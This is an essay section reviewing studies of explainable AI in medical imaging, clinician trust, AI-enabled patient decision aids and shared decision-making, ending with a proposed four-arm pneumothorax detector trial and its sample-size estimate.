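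Many studies of explanations measure only whether clinicians trust the software more. According to *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024), four of seven imaging studies found that explanations went with higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. Higher trust helps patients only if clinicians still distrust the software when it is wrong. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, clinicians most trusted the explanation closest to their own reasoning. A different kind of explanation let them check individual tumours and find errors, but didn't show whether the software had combined its findings sensibly.

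On the concepts-first view, we would expect clinicians to trust software more when its reasons match theirs. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports a direct measurement. Clinicians chose the features that supported their own diagnosis of a skin lesion. The researchers then calculated how far these overlapped with the features the AI named, using only the 871 readings in which the clinician and the AI reached the same diagnosis. This comes close to measuring agreement on the evidence, at least as each reported it.

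Clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when their reasons overlapped more with its reasons. The correlation was 0.087 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.15), so overlap was associated with less than 1% of the variation in trust. Clinicians who agreed with the AI's diagnosis mostly trusted it about as much whether or not they shared its reasons. They would therefore be unlikely to catch a model that gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

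### From the clinician to the patient

A clinician who catches an error in the image findings still has to keep it out of what the patient reads. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-written patient messages that contained errors. More than half of the physicians failed to find and correct all the errors, and 35 to 45% sent faulty messages unedited. These messages were not image reports, but a clinician who approves a summary of a scan has to do the same kind of checking, often under as much time pressure.

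Asking the software to check itself is a poor substitute. Di Palma and colleagues cite an evaluation of ten language models on written cases, in which asking "Are you sure?" made the models less accurate overall because they abandoned more correct answers than wrong ones. They also recommend that clinicians ask patients to explain the reason for the plan in their own words. The man with the collapsed lung might then reveal that he still thinks he can't heal without a drain.

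Patients sometimes use image-reading software before they see a clinician. *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that estimated the chance of skin cancer from photographs patients sent in. Sixty percent of the patients thought it would speed up diagnosis, and 85% worried about its accuracy without a physical examination. The worry seems sensible, but neither figure measures whether the tool left patients better informed.

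### What decision aids achieve without reading images

There is far more evidence about the last step. A decision aid is a booklet, video or program that explains a patient's options and their likely results, and often helps her work out which results matter most to her. Researchers judge these aids by several outcomes. *Decision quality* usually combines what the patient knows with how well her choice matches her goals. *Decisional conflict* is how much she feels uncertain, uninformed or unclear about her values. The fit between choice and values, which Debrabander and Mertes called value-congruence, can also be a separate outcome.

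The comparison without AI comes from the Cochrane review of decision aids, which Dawn Stacey and colleagues updated in 2024 and which covers 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those who had usual care to make an informed choice that fitted their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). If 40 in 100 people make such a choice with usual care, about 70 in 100 would with an aid. The reviewers had moderate confidence in this result. People who used an aid also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge. On the decisional conflict scales, they scored about 10 points lower for feeling uninformed and 8 points lower for feeling unclear about their values.

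Most of these aids used no AI, so patients could benefit without anyone aligning a model's concepts with a clinician's. Someone still had to diagnose the patient correctly, because an aid about treating a disease is meant for patients who have it.

In the best-known trial of an AI-enabled decision aid, published in 2021, Prakash Jayakumar and colleagues randomised 129 patients with knee osteoarthritis who were considering a knee replacement. All received educational material. The 69 in the intervention group also answered questions about their preferences and received personal predictions of how they would fare after surgery. They scored 20 points higher than the control group on a 100-point scale of decision quality. They also reported more involvement in the decision, greater satisfaction and somewhat better knee function four to six months later. The aid didn't significantly change the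 length of consultations, the share of patients who had surgery, or treatment concordance, the trial's closest measure of whether treatment matched preferences.

The aid predicts treatment results and doesn't read X-rays. So in this setting, software could help patients make better-informed decisions without any agreement on image findings. The patients' osteoarthritis was already established, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the software had to find the disease first.

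The trial also doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Only the intervention group was asked about preferences, and those questions may account for part of the gain. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Shared Decision Making*, Abbasgholizadeh Rahimi, Cwintal and colleagues (2022) found no information in the trial report about the accuracy of the predictions or the data behind them. Di Palma and colleagues recommend comparing AI-supported care with both usual care and a good decision aid that uses no AI. If patients did equally well with either aid, hospitals could use the simpler one.

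### Why the reviews give no overall effect

The relational framework that Di Palma and colleagues published in 2026 draws on two systematic reviews, and neither team of reviewers could calculate an average effect of AI on shared decisions. The first review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence for collaborative care planning* (Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues, 2025), covers 39 publications selected from 1,009 search results. They include trials, prediction models, interviews, plans for future studies and philosophical essays, which are too different for an average to be meaningful. The review lists the knee trial as favourable evidence. It also includes designs for two later trials, one of an aid for choosing how to give birth after a caesarean and one of a tool to prevent heart damage from cancer treatment, but no results from either.

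The second review, by Hassan and colleagues, covers 26 studies of what patients and clinicians thought of AI-enabled aids. Patients mostly found the aids easy to use. Clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors, and too much or too little treatment. The studies had no control groups, so the reviewers could not estimate the aids' effects.

Some of the opinions suggest that predictions can change plans. Of the patients who used a surgical risk calculator, 90% found it particularly useful, and 39% considered postponing their operation to get fitter first. But the review doesn't establish how many postponed it, or whether those who did were glad.

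Abbasgholizadeh Rahimi and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the AI be used when the clinician and patient make the decision. Only six of 894 articles met it, and two of those described the same system. The reviewers noted that the studies paid little attention to patients' values and preferences. No patient or clinician had helped design any of the tools.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies varied how well software and clinicians agreed on an image finding and then measured what patients decided. The experiments with clinicians didn't go past the diagnosis, which had already been made when the trials of decision aids began. MASAI followed women for years and counted cancers, but didn't measure whether the women's choices fitted their values.

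A trial could fill this gap by comparing two pneumothorax detectors, one that responds to the lung edge and one that responds partly to something irrelevant. The detectors would need the same sensitivity, specificity and calibration in the patients being studied. Otherwise, the first might lead to better decisions only because it was more accurate, which people who favour relying on tested accuracy would also have predicted. Clinicians would see what their detector had relied on. The investigators would also randomise patients to a structured conversation about their priorities or to usual care, making four groups.

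The three views predict different results. If agreement on findings must come first, the conversation should help patients only when their clinician has the well-matched detector. If tested accuracy is enough, it should make no difference which detector the clinician has. If patient values should come first, the conversation should help with either detector. The result could also be mixed if, for instance, the conversation helped with both detectors but helped more with the well-matched one.

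The usual outcomes would not detect errors shared by the software and the clinician. If both mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax, the patient could score well on decision quality, decisional conflict and the fit between his choice and his values, and still have a needless procedure. The investigators would therefore need a panel of radiologists to establish the correct finding afterwards, using later films or CT. They could then assess whether the patient would have made the same choice had he known the correct finding.

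Such a trial could also be too small to detect anything. For the usual standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), the number of patients needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients whose choices fit their values. In the invented example at the start of this section, good explanations led to better choices for 6 patients in 1,000. If 60% of choices would have fitted anyway, the trial has to distinguish 60% from 60.6%, which takes about 104,000 patients in each group. Among only those patients whom the software gets wrong, the comparison is 60% against 66%, and about 1,000 in each group would do.

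Hospitals can't identify those patients in advance. Researchers could instead take old films that the software misread and for which the correct finding is known, and have clinicians discuss them with volunteers who play the patient. This would also avoid using a detector with a known fault on real patients. But volunteers who choose a chest tube don't have to live with one for a week, so their choices may be a poor guide to what real patients would choose.
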